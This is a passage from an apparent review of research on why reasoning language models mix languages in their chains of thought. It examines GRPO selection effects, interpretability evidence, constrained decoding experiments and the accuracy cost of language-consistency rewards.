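The ranking also depends on whether one counts switches or tokens. Mixed responses contained an average of about two switches for R1-Zero and about 16 for R1. But R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens in the other language, more than twice R1's 0.38%. R1 seems to have used many short English expressions in its Chinese responses, while R1-Zero switched rarely and stayed in English for longer. Four or five responses almost entirely in English would be enough to produce R1-Zero's 0.82%.

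DeepSeek's language reward counted words, and R1 mixed languages less by that kind of measure. One would expect such a reward to leave roughly the kind of scattered English terms that R1 uses.

The languages of the training problems might also matter. DeepSeek observed that chains of thought often mix languages during reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts are in several languages, but it gives no rates. The effect may not be general. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, the Llama model trained on Ukrainian problems reasoned almost entirely in English, with or without added Korean problems. When the researchers added Korean, Chinese and English problems, about 80% of its words on Ukrainian problems were Ukrainian.

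### How a correctness reward can favour mixing

Li and colleagues propose that a correctness reward selects for language mixing, rather than just failing to penalize it, because mixed responses are right more often than the others in their group.

A small bias can have a large effect over a long training run. If each step raises the odds of a mixed-language response by 0.5%, the odds are about 54 times as high after 800 steps, which would take a model from 25% mixed responses to about 95%. If the model eventually mixes languages in every response, GRPO has no single-language responses to compare with the mixed ones, so the process also becomes hard to reverse.

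To look for this process, Li and colleagues used a model from Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), whose paper is called *Tina*. Wang, Asilis and colleagues had applied GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, training only a small set of added parameters to save money. Their reward gave correctness twice the weight of format and had no language term. They also published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Li and colleagues gave English problems from MATH500 to several of these:

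| Training step | Responses that mix | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

Up to step 800, mixed-language responses scored higher than single-language ones at every checkpoint, and their share rose from 25% to 73%, with a dip at step 600. Selection for higher scores would explain this pattern. At step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher, but mixing continued to spread.

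Each row probably describes only 64 responses, because every percentage is a multiple of 1/64. At step 0, that would make 16 mixed responses with a combined score of 7. They would have scored 4.5 in total at the single-language average, so the initial advantage of mixing is only 2.5 points. The reversal at step 1,200 has even weaker support, since only nine responses kept to one language and their lead is half a point.

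The comparison is also looser than GRPO's, which is between responses to the same problem. The differences that Li and colleagues report match the average of all the responses at a checkpoint. If those responses came from several problems, mixed responses could have scored higher because they were more common on the easier ones. The table can't rule this out, though it would be a little surprising, since QwQ-32B-Preview switched slightly more often per token in its longer responses, which tended to be on harder problems.

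The model's accuracy on the benchmark also did not rise steadily with the mixing. Wang, Asilis and colleagues report MATH500 scores of 82.6% for the starting model, 84.0% for the checkpoint at step 800, and 81.8% for the one at step 2,400. The model's average over six benchmarks peaked at step 800 and then fell by five points. If mixing had caused the higher scores, accuracy should have improved as mixing spread. Wang, Asilis and colleagues also found that the format reward in their runs often became unstable at about the time of the best checkpoint. The rise in mixing to 100% may therefore be partly a symptom of the model's writing getting worse in general.

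It is also odd that 25% of this model's initial responses to English problems mixed languages, because Li and colleagues found no mixing on such problems in two larger models distilled from R1. The smaller model may have been less stable, or its responses may have been sampled at random instead of with greedy decoding.

### Stronger evidence from controlled training

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* avoids one of these problems by measuring the same models before and after GRPO. The researchers trained them on translated school mathematics problems and rewarded only correctness. The models often switched language completely rather than mixing languages, but the proposed mechanism is the same: English attempts succeed more often, so GRPO reinforces them.

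| Model | Language of the problems | Words in that language, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 82.9%, 0.3% | 53.8%, 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 94.2%, 84.1% | 58.3%, 74.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 98.8%, 99.3% | 34.8%, 39.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Thai | 87.2%, 8.3% | 36.6%, 68.3% |

The Llama model stopped reasoning in Ukrainian but mostly kept reasoning in Thai, while the Qwen model did the opposite. So the outcome doesn't depend only on how common a language is in pretraining text. The Llama model that kept reasoning in Thai gained 16 points of accuracy, which shows that a model can learn a good deal without changing language. The paper gives one result for each combination of model and language, so chance may have affected which models switched.

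In the Llama model's Ukrainian run, English suddenly replaced Ukrainian between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy rose sharply over the same period.

Selection can only work on responses that the model produces, and the researchers tested this by making sampling less random. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8, 81.2% of the Llama model's words were still Ukrainian. Excluding the least probable tokens had a similar effect. These settings probably made English attempts too rare for GRPO to reinforce, even though they worked better. Each change also reduced final accuracy by at least five points.

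Harder problems made a change of language more likely. After 2,000 steps on Korean school problems, the Qwen model wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training set, the figure was 14.5%. They argue that difficulty widens the gap between the model's abilities in English and Korean, which gives successful English attempts a larger advantage. The added problems also made the training set more varied, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

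*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats the effect as established and calls GRPO-style training a known amplifier of drift towards a model's dominant language. This seems fair when a model switches languages completely. It is less certain that selection also explains the English terms in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese, because a single borrowed word probably affects whether an answer is right much less than reasoning in a stronger language does.

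### What the switches look like

Li and colleagues read through QwQ-32B-Preview's responses and found four common patterns. In these shortened examples, italicized words were in English in the original and the rest is translated from Chinese.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| A more precise or shorter expression | When x = 0, the division becomes *undefined* |
| A technical term | I remember there is a *Pythagorean identity* |
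| A stock phrase | *Wait a minute*, I need to confirm this conclusion |
| A full switch when stuck | Maybe I misunderstood something. Or, *perhaps the problem is to show that…* |

The first pattern was the most common. Li and colleagues suggest that "undefined" is clearer than its two Chinese equivalents, since one can also mean "meaningless" and the other can imply "not yet defined". The English word also takes one token, compared with two for either Chinese expression. The model occasionally did the reverse, as when it wrote the Chinese word for "similar" in an English sentence about similar triangles.

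Saving tokens is unlikely to be the direct cause of language mixing. A plain correctness reward does not favor brevity unless a response is close to its length limit, and saving one token hardly matters in a response of 1,500 tokens. Pretraining is a simpler explanation for many of the single-word switches, especially those involving technical terms, because Chinese web pages often use English words in the same places.

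Stock phrases probably have a different origin. Li and colleagues think the model may have picked up "Final Answer" and similar phrases from English examples during fine-tuning. A phrase like "wait a minute" marks the start of a check, and the model may have learned the checking and the English phrase together.

In the fourth pattern, the model runs into difficulty and switches to English, sometimes for the rest of the response. Li and colleagues compare this to clearing one's mind, but note that the model often still fails to solve the problem. This makes the pattern a poor example of mixing that spread because it worked. Training could still have selected for it, because on a very hard problem a switched response only needs to succeed more often than the others in its group.

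These patterns come from one model and one pair of languages. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) draws on about 7,000 responses from 15 models to prompts in 18 languages. The models often switched languages to quote the question in its original language while reasoning in another, or to translate part of it into a language with more training data. Lin and Jurgens compare the translations to people falling back on the language they know best.

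Lin and Jurgens found that English usually dominated the mixed reasoning. For prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai, the dominant language was often Chinese, although these three languages are unrelated to one another and use different scripts. This fits the idea that models switch towards languages with plenty of training data rather than towards related languages. Some switches also have a purpose that a word count can't detect, as the quotations show.

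Wang, Lange and colleagues found the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing was also greater in science and mathematics than in the humanities, and it increased as the questions got harder. For the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. The final answers stayed closer to the language of the question than the reasoning did, which the researchers attribute to training that supervises the answer but not the reasoning.

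### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output determines the probability of each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same final calculation to earlier layers to see which token the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Wang, Lange and colleagues used it on three of the distilled R1 models and recorded the script of the top token at each layer. They looked at scripts instead of languages because many languages share tokens.

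When the distilled Llama model received puzzles in Hindi, Latin script dominated most of its layers, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the last few. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common and Devanagari less common, both in the layers and in the written reasoning. Across the three models, the correlations between internal and written use of a script ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1 for Arabic and Hindi questions.

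Wang, Lange and colleagues conclude that mixing reflects the scripts that a model prefers internally. On this view, a model given Hindi input works largely in representations close to English and converts them to Hindi at the end, so it switches to English when that conversion fails or doesn't happen. This is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares averages at only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. The model's layers also produce the written text, so the layers and the text will inevitably agree to some extent. The analysis also doesn't show which stage of training created the preference, as the researchers acknowledge.

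*Qwen-Scope* provides more direct evidence because its researchers changed the internal activity and observed the effect. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to something recognizable. In all five models they examined, a feature that responded to Chinese text grew stronger over the tokens before an unexpected switch to Chinese and peaked at the switch.

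The researchers then subtracted this feature from the model's activity just before the switch. This reduced how often the model switched to Chinese, and subtracting more of the feature had a larger effect. Subtracting the feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference. The Chinese feature's activity therefore helps cause the switch.

They also fine-tuned models with a penalty on the feature whenever the text was supposed to be in another language. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the proportion of responses with unexpected Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%. The method was less effective on an 8-billion-parameter model, where the proportion fell from 0.96% to 0.66%.

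The experiment used ordinary multilingual responses, in which switches were rare mistakes, so the result may not hold for long chains of thought. It also does not show why the Chinese feature grows stronger. This could be a habit from pretraining, or the next word could be easier to find in Chinese, or RLVR could have reinforced the feature. Measuring the feature at successive checkpoints of a reasoning model would help distinguish these explanations. If RLVR selects for mixing, the feature should become active more often during training, even on problems where the model previously kept to one language.

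## Whether language mixing helps the reasoning

If a correctness reward selects for language mixing, as Li and colleagues propose, then mixing should make correct answers more likely. Researchers have tested this by comparing responses that mix languages with responses that don't, by blocking language switches during generation, and by training models on deliberately mixed reasoning. Comparing responses can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of whatever led the model to mix. Blocking switches or training on mixed reasoning could isolate the effect of mixing in principle, but each also changes something else.

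### Comparing mixed and unmixed responses

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Logic-RL* that language mixing hurts reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles in English. In each puzzle, the model had to work out which of three to seven characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. The reward was 1 or −1 for format, plus 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. It had no term for language, and Chinese words gradually began to appear in the English reasoning.

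The researchers compared the answer rewards of responses with and without a particular word to find out which habits helped. Responses with "verify" scored higher, and responses with certain words from other languages generally scored lower. They conclude that language mixing significantly reduces reasoning ability and that developers should penalize it.

This is only a correlation, and another result from the same analysis shows why it is weak evidence of cause. Responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average, while those containing "reevaluate" scored lower, though a hyphen can't improve the reasoning. "Recheck" also went with low scores, which Xie and colleagues explain as a sign that the model was unsure of its answer. Chinese words could be the same kind of symptom. They also became more common while training raised the model's accuracy on the puzzles from 19% to 89%,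 so a comparison over time would have made them look beneficial. The researchers suggest that Chinese tokens might put the network into states that earn higher rewards, but they call for experiments on whether switching languages helps.

Lin and Jurgens analyze a much larger dataset of 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned variants to questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Their statistical model adjusts for differences between models, languages and questions. Responses that reasoned mainly in English had about 54% higher odds of being correct than those that reasoned mainly in the language of the question. Among the mixed responses, those with a more even balance of languages were more likely to be correct, but those that switched more often for their length were less likely to be. Both can be true because a response can be half in English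 and half in Swahili with only one switch. Responses were also more likely to be correct when their switches used the right words, but slightly less likely when the switches read smoothly.

The adjustment can't rule out every alternative explanation. Even among attempts at the same question, some go worse than others, and going badly may itself cause more language switches.

In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker association in favour of mixing. They trained models to choose, for each problem, between reasoning in English and reasoning in another language. They then took the cases where the trained model had not chosen to switch, and grouped them by whether it mixed languages more or less within its reasoning than the original model had. The net gain for each group is the number of problems that only the trained model solved minus the number that only the original model solved,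 as a share of all problems. On school mathematics, the net gain was 0.26% where mixing had increased and 0.21% where it had decreased. On translated competition problems, the figures were 0.85% and 0.11%.

The first difference is one answer in 2,000. The second is larger, but both groups improved on both tests, so much of the gain must have come from something other than extra mixing. Ye and colleagues present the result as an association and suggest it might guide reward design. Using it that way seems premature for effects this small.

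### Blocking one of the languages

Constrained decoding, which blocks chosen tokens while a model writes, allows a more direct test. To keep the reasoning in Chinese, the decoding program sets the probability of every English token to zero before it picks the next token. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $P(v)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $v$, the new probabilities are:

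$$P_A(v) = \begin{cases} P(v)/\alpha & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \alpha = \sum_{w \in A} P(w)$$

Dividing by $\alpha$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The same model can then attempt the same problems with and without the ban, so problem difficulty can't explain a difference between the two sets of answers. If accuracy changes by more than chance would produce, the ban caused it.

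Li and colleagues blocked language switching in QwQ-32B-Preview, which had mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese problems. Their program still allowed mathematical notation and always picked the most probable allowed token. Forcing the model to reason in Chinese lowered its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0017, so a drop this large would be very unlikely if the ban had no effect on average.

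The p-value also indicates roughly how many answers changed. If the test was two-sided, a net loss of 28 problems with that p-value implies that the ban turned about 54 correct answers into wrong ones and about 26 wrong answers into correct ones. The ban therefore changed the model's reasoning in ways that sometimes helped, rather than just removing a useful tool.

The result was the reverse on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from China's college entrance examination, where the model did better when it had to reason only in Chinese. Li and colleagues argue that the model is stronger in Chinese on questions of this type, which it would mostly have seen in Chinese during pretraining, but switches to English out of habit because switching usually helps. The set is small, so each problem changes the score by almost a percentage point.

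The model's scores without any ban make this explanation more convincing:

| Test | Chinese prompts, no ban | English prompts, no ban | Effect of banning English on Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 5.6 points lower |
| Gaokao Cloze | 87.7% | 84.3% | Higher |

Losing access to English lowered the model's score on MATH500, where it did slightly better with English prompts, and raised it on Gaokao Cloze, where it did better with Chinese prompts. The model hardly ever mixed languages on the English version of MATH500, so its 92.6% there is close to a score for reasoning in English alone, and it is higher than the 90.6% for Chinese prompts with mixing. Mixing did not beat reasoning in the stronger language on either test. The MATH500 experiment shows only that some English is better than none for a model that reasons better in English, not that two languages together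 are better than either alone.

Wang, Lange and colleagues used similar masks on logic puzzles, but blocked scripts instead of languages. Restricting the reasoning to the script of the question lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 for English and Chinese questions. For questions in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese, accuracy rose when the model had to reason in Latin script. Again, the models did best when they stayed in a language they handled well.

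The small losses for English and Chinese don't prove that mixing is useless, because a ban has little effect on a model that seldom mixes languages. Blocking scripts also doesn't stop a model from mixing languages that share a script, such as English and Spanish.

### Whether the masking itself does damage

Concluding that English was helping because blocking it lowered accuracy assumes that blocking has no other effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may reduce performance by itself.

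According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), masking distorts the model's probabilities most when $\alpha$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, is small, and the distortion adds up over the steps. In the usual measure, each step contributes $\log(1/\alpha)$. When the model was already very likely to write Chinese, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the mask changes almost nothing. When it had a 90% probability of writing "undefined", $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the mask forces an unlikely continuation.

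QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about seven times per Chinese problem, counting both directions, so it moved into English three or four times. If Chinese had a probability of 0.1 at each of four such points, the model, sampling freely, would have stayed in Chinese at all four only about once in 10,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning had trained it on the text it normally wrote, so it probably had little practice in continuing from text that stayed in Chinese throughout.

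A mask also doesn't account for what comes later. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that masking one step at a time generally isn't equivalent to choosing among the complete texts that satisfy the constraint, which would require weighting each token by the chance that the model could then finish without breaking the rule. Suppose the model has two Chinese words to choose from. The first has a probability of 6% but leads to an all-Chinese solution only 10% of the time. The second has a probability of 4% and leads to one 90% of the time. Among all-Chinese solutions, 86% would use the second word. With the mask, the first word still has a 60% chance of being chosen, and a program that always picks the most probable token will choose it every time. The model then soon reaches another point where it would naturally use English, and the mask has to intervene again.

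Some evidence suggests that masking is less harmful than its reputation. Earlier researchers had found that models reason worse when a program forces them to write in a strict data format. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models on mathematics and letter puzzles, keeping the prompt and required format the same with and without masking. The models did at least as well with masking as without it. Most of the apparent harm had come from asking for a different kind of output.

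They also prove that masking the final answer can't hurt if the reasoning is fixed and the mask permits the correct answer. Along the path to that answer, the mask only removes competitors. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer and $\alpha_t$ is the allowed probability at step $t$, then

$$P_A(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t \alpha_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no $\alpha_t$ is greater than 1. Telling the program that an answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999, for instance, can only raise the chance of the right one.

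But the proof doesn't cover restrictions on the reasoning, such as a ban on English. A ban removes good chains of thought along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues show that this could raise or lower accuracy. In their one experiment on restricting the reasoning, they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which generally helped but lowered one model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6%. So a constraint unrelated to language that affects only the first few words can reduce accuracy about as much as the ban on English did on MATH500.

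The Gaokao result shows that masking doesn't always lower accuracy, even in the same model with the same kind of mask. But the benefit of staying in the stronger language may have outweighed any harm masking did there. The 5.6 points therefore probably include some damage from the masking, and nobody has measured how much.

A control experiment would help measure how much of the accuracy loss comes from forcing the model off its preferred words. Researchers could ban a set of Chinese words that the model uses about as often and as confidently as English words in the same reasoning. The model would then have to replace its preferred word equally often but could still switch languages. If accuracy on MATH500 still fell by five points, the original loss would have little to do with English. If accuracy hardly changed, the case for a benefit from English would be much stronger.

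### Predicting which switches help

Li and colleagues also tried to improve on the model's own language switching. They trained a probe, a small network that takes a larger model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a switch would help.

1. They collected places where QwQ-32B-Preview had switched languages, and added places where it had been undecided between English and Chinese.
2. At each place, they generated the rest of the solution twice, once with the switch and once without it. They blocked or forced the switch at that one token and let the model continue freely.
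3. They labelled the switch helpful if only the version with it reached the correct answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral if the outcome was the same.
4. They trained the probe to predict the label from the activity of five of the model's layers, along with the direction of the switch, whether it was natural, and how undecided the model had been.
5. When the model solved new problems, the program blocked natural switches that the probe considered harmful and forced switches that it considered helpful.

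Most language switches made no difference. Of the 2,670 that the researchers labelled for Gaokao Cloze, 2,020 were neutral, 382 were helpful and 268 were harmful. Helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones, but some of both will be due to luck, since changing any word in a long solution can change its final answer.

Over five random splits of the problems into training and test sets, the probe raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze (standard deviation 2.12). Each test set contained a fifth of the problems, which is about 24 for Gaokao Cloze. One problem there changes accuracy by about four points, so the average gain on Gaokao Cloze is less than one problem per test.

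The probe's score on the labelled switches also casts doubt on the Gaokao gain. This score, the decision utility, adds 1 for blocking a harmful switch or forcing a helpful one, subtracts 1 for the opposite mistakes, and averages over all the switches. The researchers estimate that a Chinese problem offers about eight opportunities to switch, so multiplying the utility by eight gives a rough prediction of the gain in accuracy:

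| Test | Average utility | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.0056 | 4.5 points | 1.62 points |
| Gaokao Cloze | 0.00014 | 0.1 points | 2.92 points |

On Gaokao Cloze, the probe failed to distinguish helpful language switches from harmful ones, yet accuracy rose more than on MATH500. A probe trained on MATH500 had slightly negative utility on Gaokao Cloze and still produced a gain of 2.12 points. Either the utility measure leaves out something important, or these gains are mostly noise. The MATH500 result is more believable because the utility there is positive and the test set is larger.

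Even a reliable gain would show only that better-chosen switches improve on the model's habits, not that mixing itself helps, because the probe blocks switches as well as forcing them. About two thirds of its interventions on Gaokao Cloze favoured English, which suggests that it did more than keep the model in its stronger language for those problems. In one example, it replaced the Chinese word for "expression" with "notation" to match a word the model had just used in English, which seems unlikely to change the answer.

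### Training on mixed reasoning

Language mixing can also be studied without a mask, by training models to mix languages. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with Korean in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*. They fine-tuned two smaller models on a larger model's solutions to Korean questions, training separate versions of each to reason in English, in Korean, and in a mixture of the two. The mixture was mostly English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. The researchers discarded any mixed example in which Korean made up less than 5% or more than 20% of the characters.

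They tested the models on Korean language and culture, on translated competition mathematics, and on a broad set of Korean exam questions:

| Model | Reasoning language | Language and culture | Mathematics | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | English | 50.3 | 48.1 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Korean | 40.6 | 25.6 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mixed | 54.9 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | English | 66.2 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
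| Kanana-1.5-8B | Korean | 67.2 | 31.8 | 53.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Mixed | 74.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 |

Mixed reasoning had the highest score in five of the six comparisons. Its large lead over Korean in mathematics is little evidence that mixing helps, because English alone has a similar lead. The comparison with English is more informative, since the mixed reasoning was also mostly English. Mixing's advantage over English is clearest on language and culture, at 4.6 and 8.4 points for the two models. On the exam questions it is less than a point. In mathematics, mixing is 7.7 points ahead in one model and 3.1 behind in the other. The mathematics scores are all multiples of 1/129, so these differences are probably ten and four problems. The researchers evaluated each version only once.

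Son and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern. A model that reasons about a Korean question in English has to translate it first, and it often mistranslates culture-specific terms and loses track of the original wording as it reasons. Keeping the key terms in Korean avoids this. This evidence comes closest to showing that two languages can do better than either alone, but the benefit comes mainly from preserving the original question, so there is little reason to expect the same from English words scattered through a Chinese algebra problem.

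Lin and Jurgens had less success in teaching models to mix languages. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, using a million tokens for each model, language and task. The training examples included mixed reasoning from a stronger model and English reasoning with random steps replaced by translations. Neither kind changed the models' language switching much. The results may differ from the Korean study's because Son and colleagues trained their models more, on at least 50,000 long examples, or because Lin and Jurgens started with models that already had established reasoning patterns.

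Practice in translating ordinary sentences into English, with no reasoning in the examples, did change the switching. The models then switched less densely and chose more accurate words when they did, and their accuracy in four languages with little training data rose by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1). Lin and Jurgens used a statistical analysis to attribute part of the gain to the change in switching. But translation practice probably also helps a model understand a question in Igbo or Amharic, and better understanding would make both its answers and its translations of terms during reasoning more accurate.

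## What a language-consistency reward costs in accuracy

How much accuracy a model loses from a language-consistency reward depends on what the reward makes it change. In experiments, models lost much more accuracy when they had to reason in a language they handled less well than when they only had to stop mixing in stray foreign words.

### Stopping stray mixing

The best-known evidence on stray language mixing is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the small models DeepSeek had distilled from R1, by reinforcement learning with and without the language-consistency reward. The model's language consistency gradually declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The two versions did about equally well in mathematics, but the version with the reward did slightly worse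 in programming.

DeepSeek published these results as a graph, with no scores in the text. The graph also appears in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), and its axes limit how large the effects could be. The consistency axis runs from 0.86 to 1.00 over 5,000 training steps, so even without the reward the model kept about 86% or more of its words in the target language. The axis for LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, runs from 0.38 to 0.50, so the loss in programming was at most about 12 percentage points, and probably much less, since DeepSeek calls it slight.

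The "slight degradation" that DeepSeek mentions while describing R1's training comes from an ablation on a model with about a hundredth of R1's parameters, so the effect on R1 could easily have been different. DeepSeek reports no version of R1 trained without the reward. R1's score on AIME 2024 rose during the stage that introduced the reward, but it might have risen more or less without it.

DeepSeek doesn't explain why performance suffered in programming but not in mathematics. The word count may be partly responsible, since it can penalize unavoidable English terms, which are common in programming. The difference could also be due to chance, since the graph compares only one run of each kind. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people prefer readable output.

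Mistral's paper *Magistral* reports that the language reward and the translated problems were enough to make the model follow the user's language "while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks". The paper's ablations don't test the language reward. Mistral ran preliminary experiments without language constraints, which may be the basis for the claim, but it gives no scores for them.

### Reasoning in the user's language

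Mistral also tested Magistral Medium on AIME 2024 in six other languages, and the model reasoned and answered in the language of the problem throughout:

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6% |
| Spanish | 69.3% |
| French | 68.5% |
| German | 66.8% |
| Italian | 66.7% |
| Russian | 65.0% |
| Chinese | 63.7% |

The scores in the other languages are 4.3 to 9.9 points below the English score, or one to three problems out of 30. Mistral suggests that constraining the language of reasoning may explain the gap, but adds that the base model had a roughly similar one. If it did, the reward may have caused little of the gap.

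Mistral doesn't give scores by language for the base model, Mistral Medium 3, so it is unclear whether "similar" refers to points or proportions. The base model scored 26.8% in English, so a loss of 4.3 to 9.9 points would have been 16–37% of its score, compared with 6–13% of Magistral Medium's. To isolate the effect of the reasoning language, Mistral would also have needed to test Magistral Medium on, say, French problems while it reasoned in English.

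Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, changed the reasoning language while keeping the model and the problems the same, but used prompts instead of a reward. They tested six open reasoning models on 370 problems, each in 11 languages. The ordinary prompt specified which language to think in. In the other condition, they also started the model's thinking with "By request, I will start thinking in" and the name of the language, all translated into that language. A language model tends to continue in the language of the preceding text, so adding this opening was much more effective at getting the model to think in the requested language than the instruction alone.

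The table shows some of their results, averaged over the 11 languages. AIME here combines the 2024 and 2025 problems, GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems.

| Model | Test | Thinking in the requested language, without and with the opening | Accuracy, without and with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | AIME | 48.5%, 90.7% | 17.4%, 8.3% |
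| R1-Distill 14B | AIME | 40.9%, 95.9% | 27.2%, 14.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | AIME | 46.3%, 97.9% | 25.5%, 17.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B | GPQA | 42.3%, 96.6% | 40.3%, 33.4% |
| R1-Distill 32B | MGSM | 94.0%, 98.8% | 70.2%, 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | AIME | 32.9%, 95.8% | 44.8%, 29.6% |

These averages understate the effect of changing language, because many responses were in the requested language already. If the opening affected only the responses that would otherwise have been in the wrong language, the loss for those responses is the overall loss divided by the share that changed. For the two 32-billion-parameter models on AIME, this gives:

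$$\frac{25.5-17.0}{0.979-0.463}\approx 16 \qquad\qquad \frac{44.8-29.6}{0.958-0.329}\approx 24$$

Changing the language lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 16 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other. On MGSM, the first model already complied 94% of the time, and its accuracy didn't fall.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as models get larger, which is true of the proportion of accuracy lost on AIME but not of the number of points. The two largest models lost about a third of their accuracy, and the other four lost between 44% and 52%. The largest loss in points, 15.2, was in the larger Skywork model, which also started with the highest accuracy.

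When the models did not follow the ordinary prompt, they generally reasoned in English or Chinese. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model reasoned in English 97% of the time when prompted to reason in French about French problems, and in Chinese 80% of the time when prompted to reason in Japanese about Japanese problems. But it reasoned in Russian almost every time it was prompted to. The full R1 also tended not to follow prompts to reason in French.

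An opening sentence forces a model to reason in a language it has hardly practised reasoning in, so training might reduce the loss of accuracy. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even with 100 examples, the model used the right language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

### The same training with and without a language reward

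The most informative experiment on how much the reward itself lowers accuracy comes from *Think Natively*, the paper on M-Thinker, which trained copies of the same model on the same problems with different rewards. It used the R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, first fine-tuning them on about 20,000 solutions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, then running GRPO with 3,000 problems in each language. The test was MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems available in ten languages. A response counted as consistent if it passed the langdetect check used in M-Thinker's reward.

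The table gives averages for the five training languages:

| Training | 1.5B: consistent | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: consistent | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| Correctness reward only | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 65.9% |
| Mistral's language bonus of 0.1 | 0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| Strict language penalty | 99.2% | 31.7% | 99.3% | 55.6% |
| Strict penalty and alignment with English | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
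| The same, after a second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 98.3% | 63.7% |

Compared with the correctness reward alone, the strict penalty lowered accuracy by 18.3 points in the smaller model and 10.4 points in the larger one, because it moved the reasoning out of English altogether. The smaller model ended up less accurate than it had been before any of this training.

M-Thinker uses an alignment reward to try to recover some of this accuracy. For each training problem, the researchers chose one of the model's own correct English solutions. DeepSeek-V3 then identified the key intermediate results in that solution, such as equations and calculated values, and estimated what fraction of them had an equivalent in the new response. A full match doubled the reward for a correct answer, but matching added nothing to the reward for a wrong one. The alignment reward recovered 3.9 of the 18.3 points in the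 smaller model and 1.6 of the 10.4 in the larger one.

The alignment reward also depends on a capable judge. Without the reward, 34.4% of the smaller model's responses were both correct and in the right language, averaged over all ten test languages. This share rose to 36.9% with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but fell to 32.9% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model.

The second round of training helped much more, and left the larger model only 2.3 points behind the one trained for correctness alone. But that round used a new selection of problems and raised the maximum response length from about 16,000 tokens to 24,000, and the model trained for correctness had no second round. A fair comparison would probably show a larger gap. The researchers also tested checkpoints every five steps from step 320 to 435 and kept the best, so the reported scores may be slightly too high.

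### Which languages cost the most

The loss in accuracy varied greatly by language. The next table shows the larger model's accuracy in each language. When trained with only the correctness reward, that model reasoned in English on all these problems.

| Language of the problems | Correctness only | Mistral's bonus | Strict penalty and alignment, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
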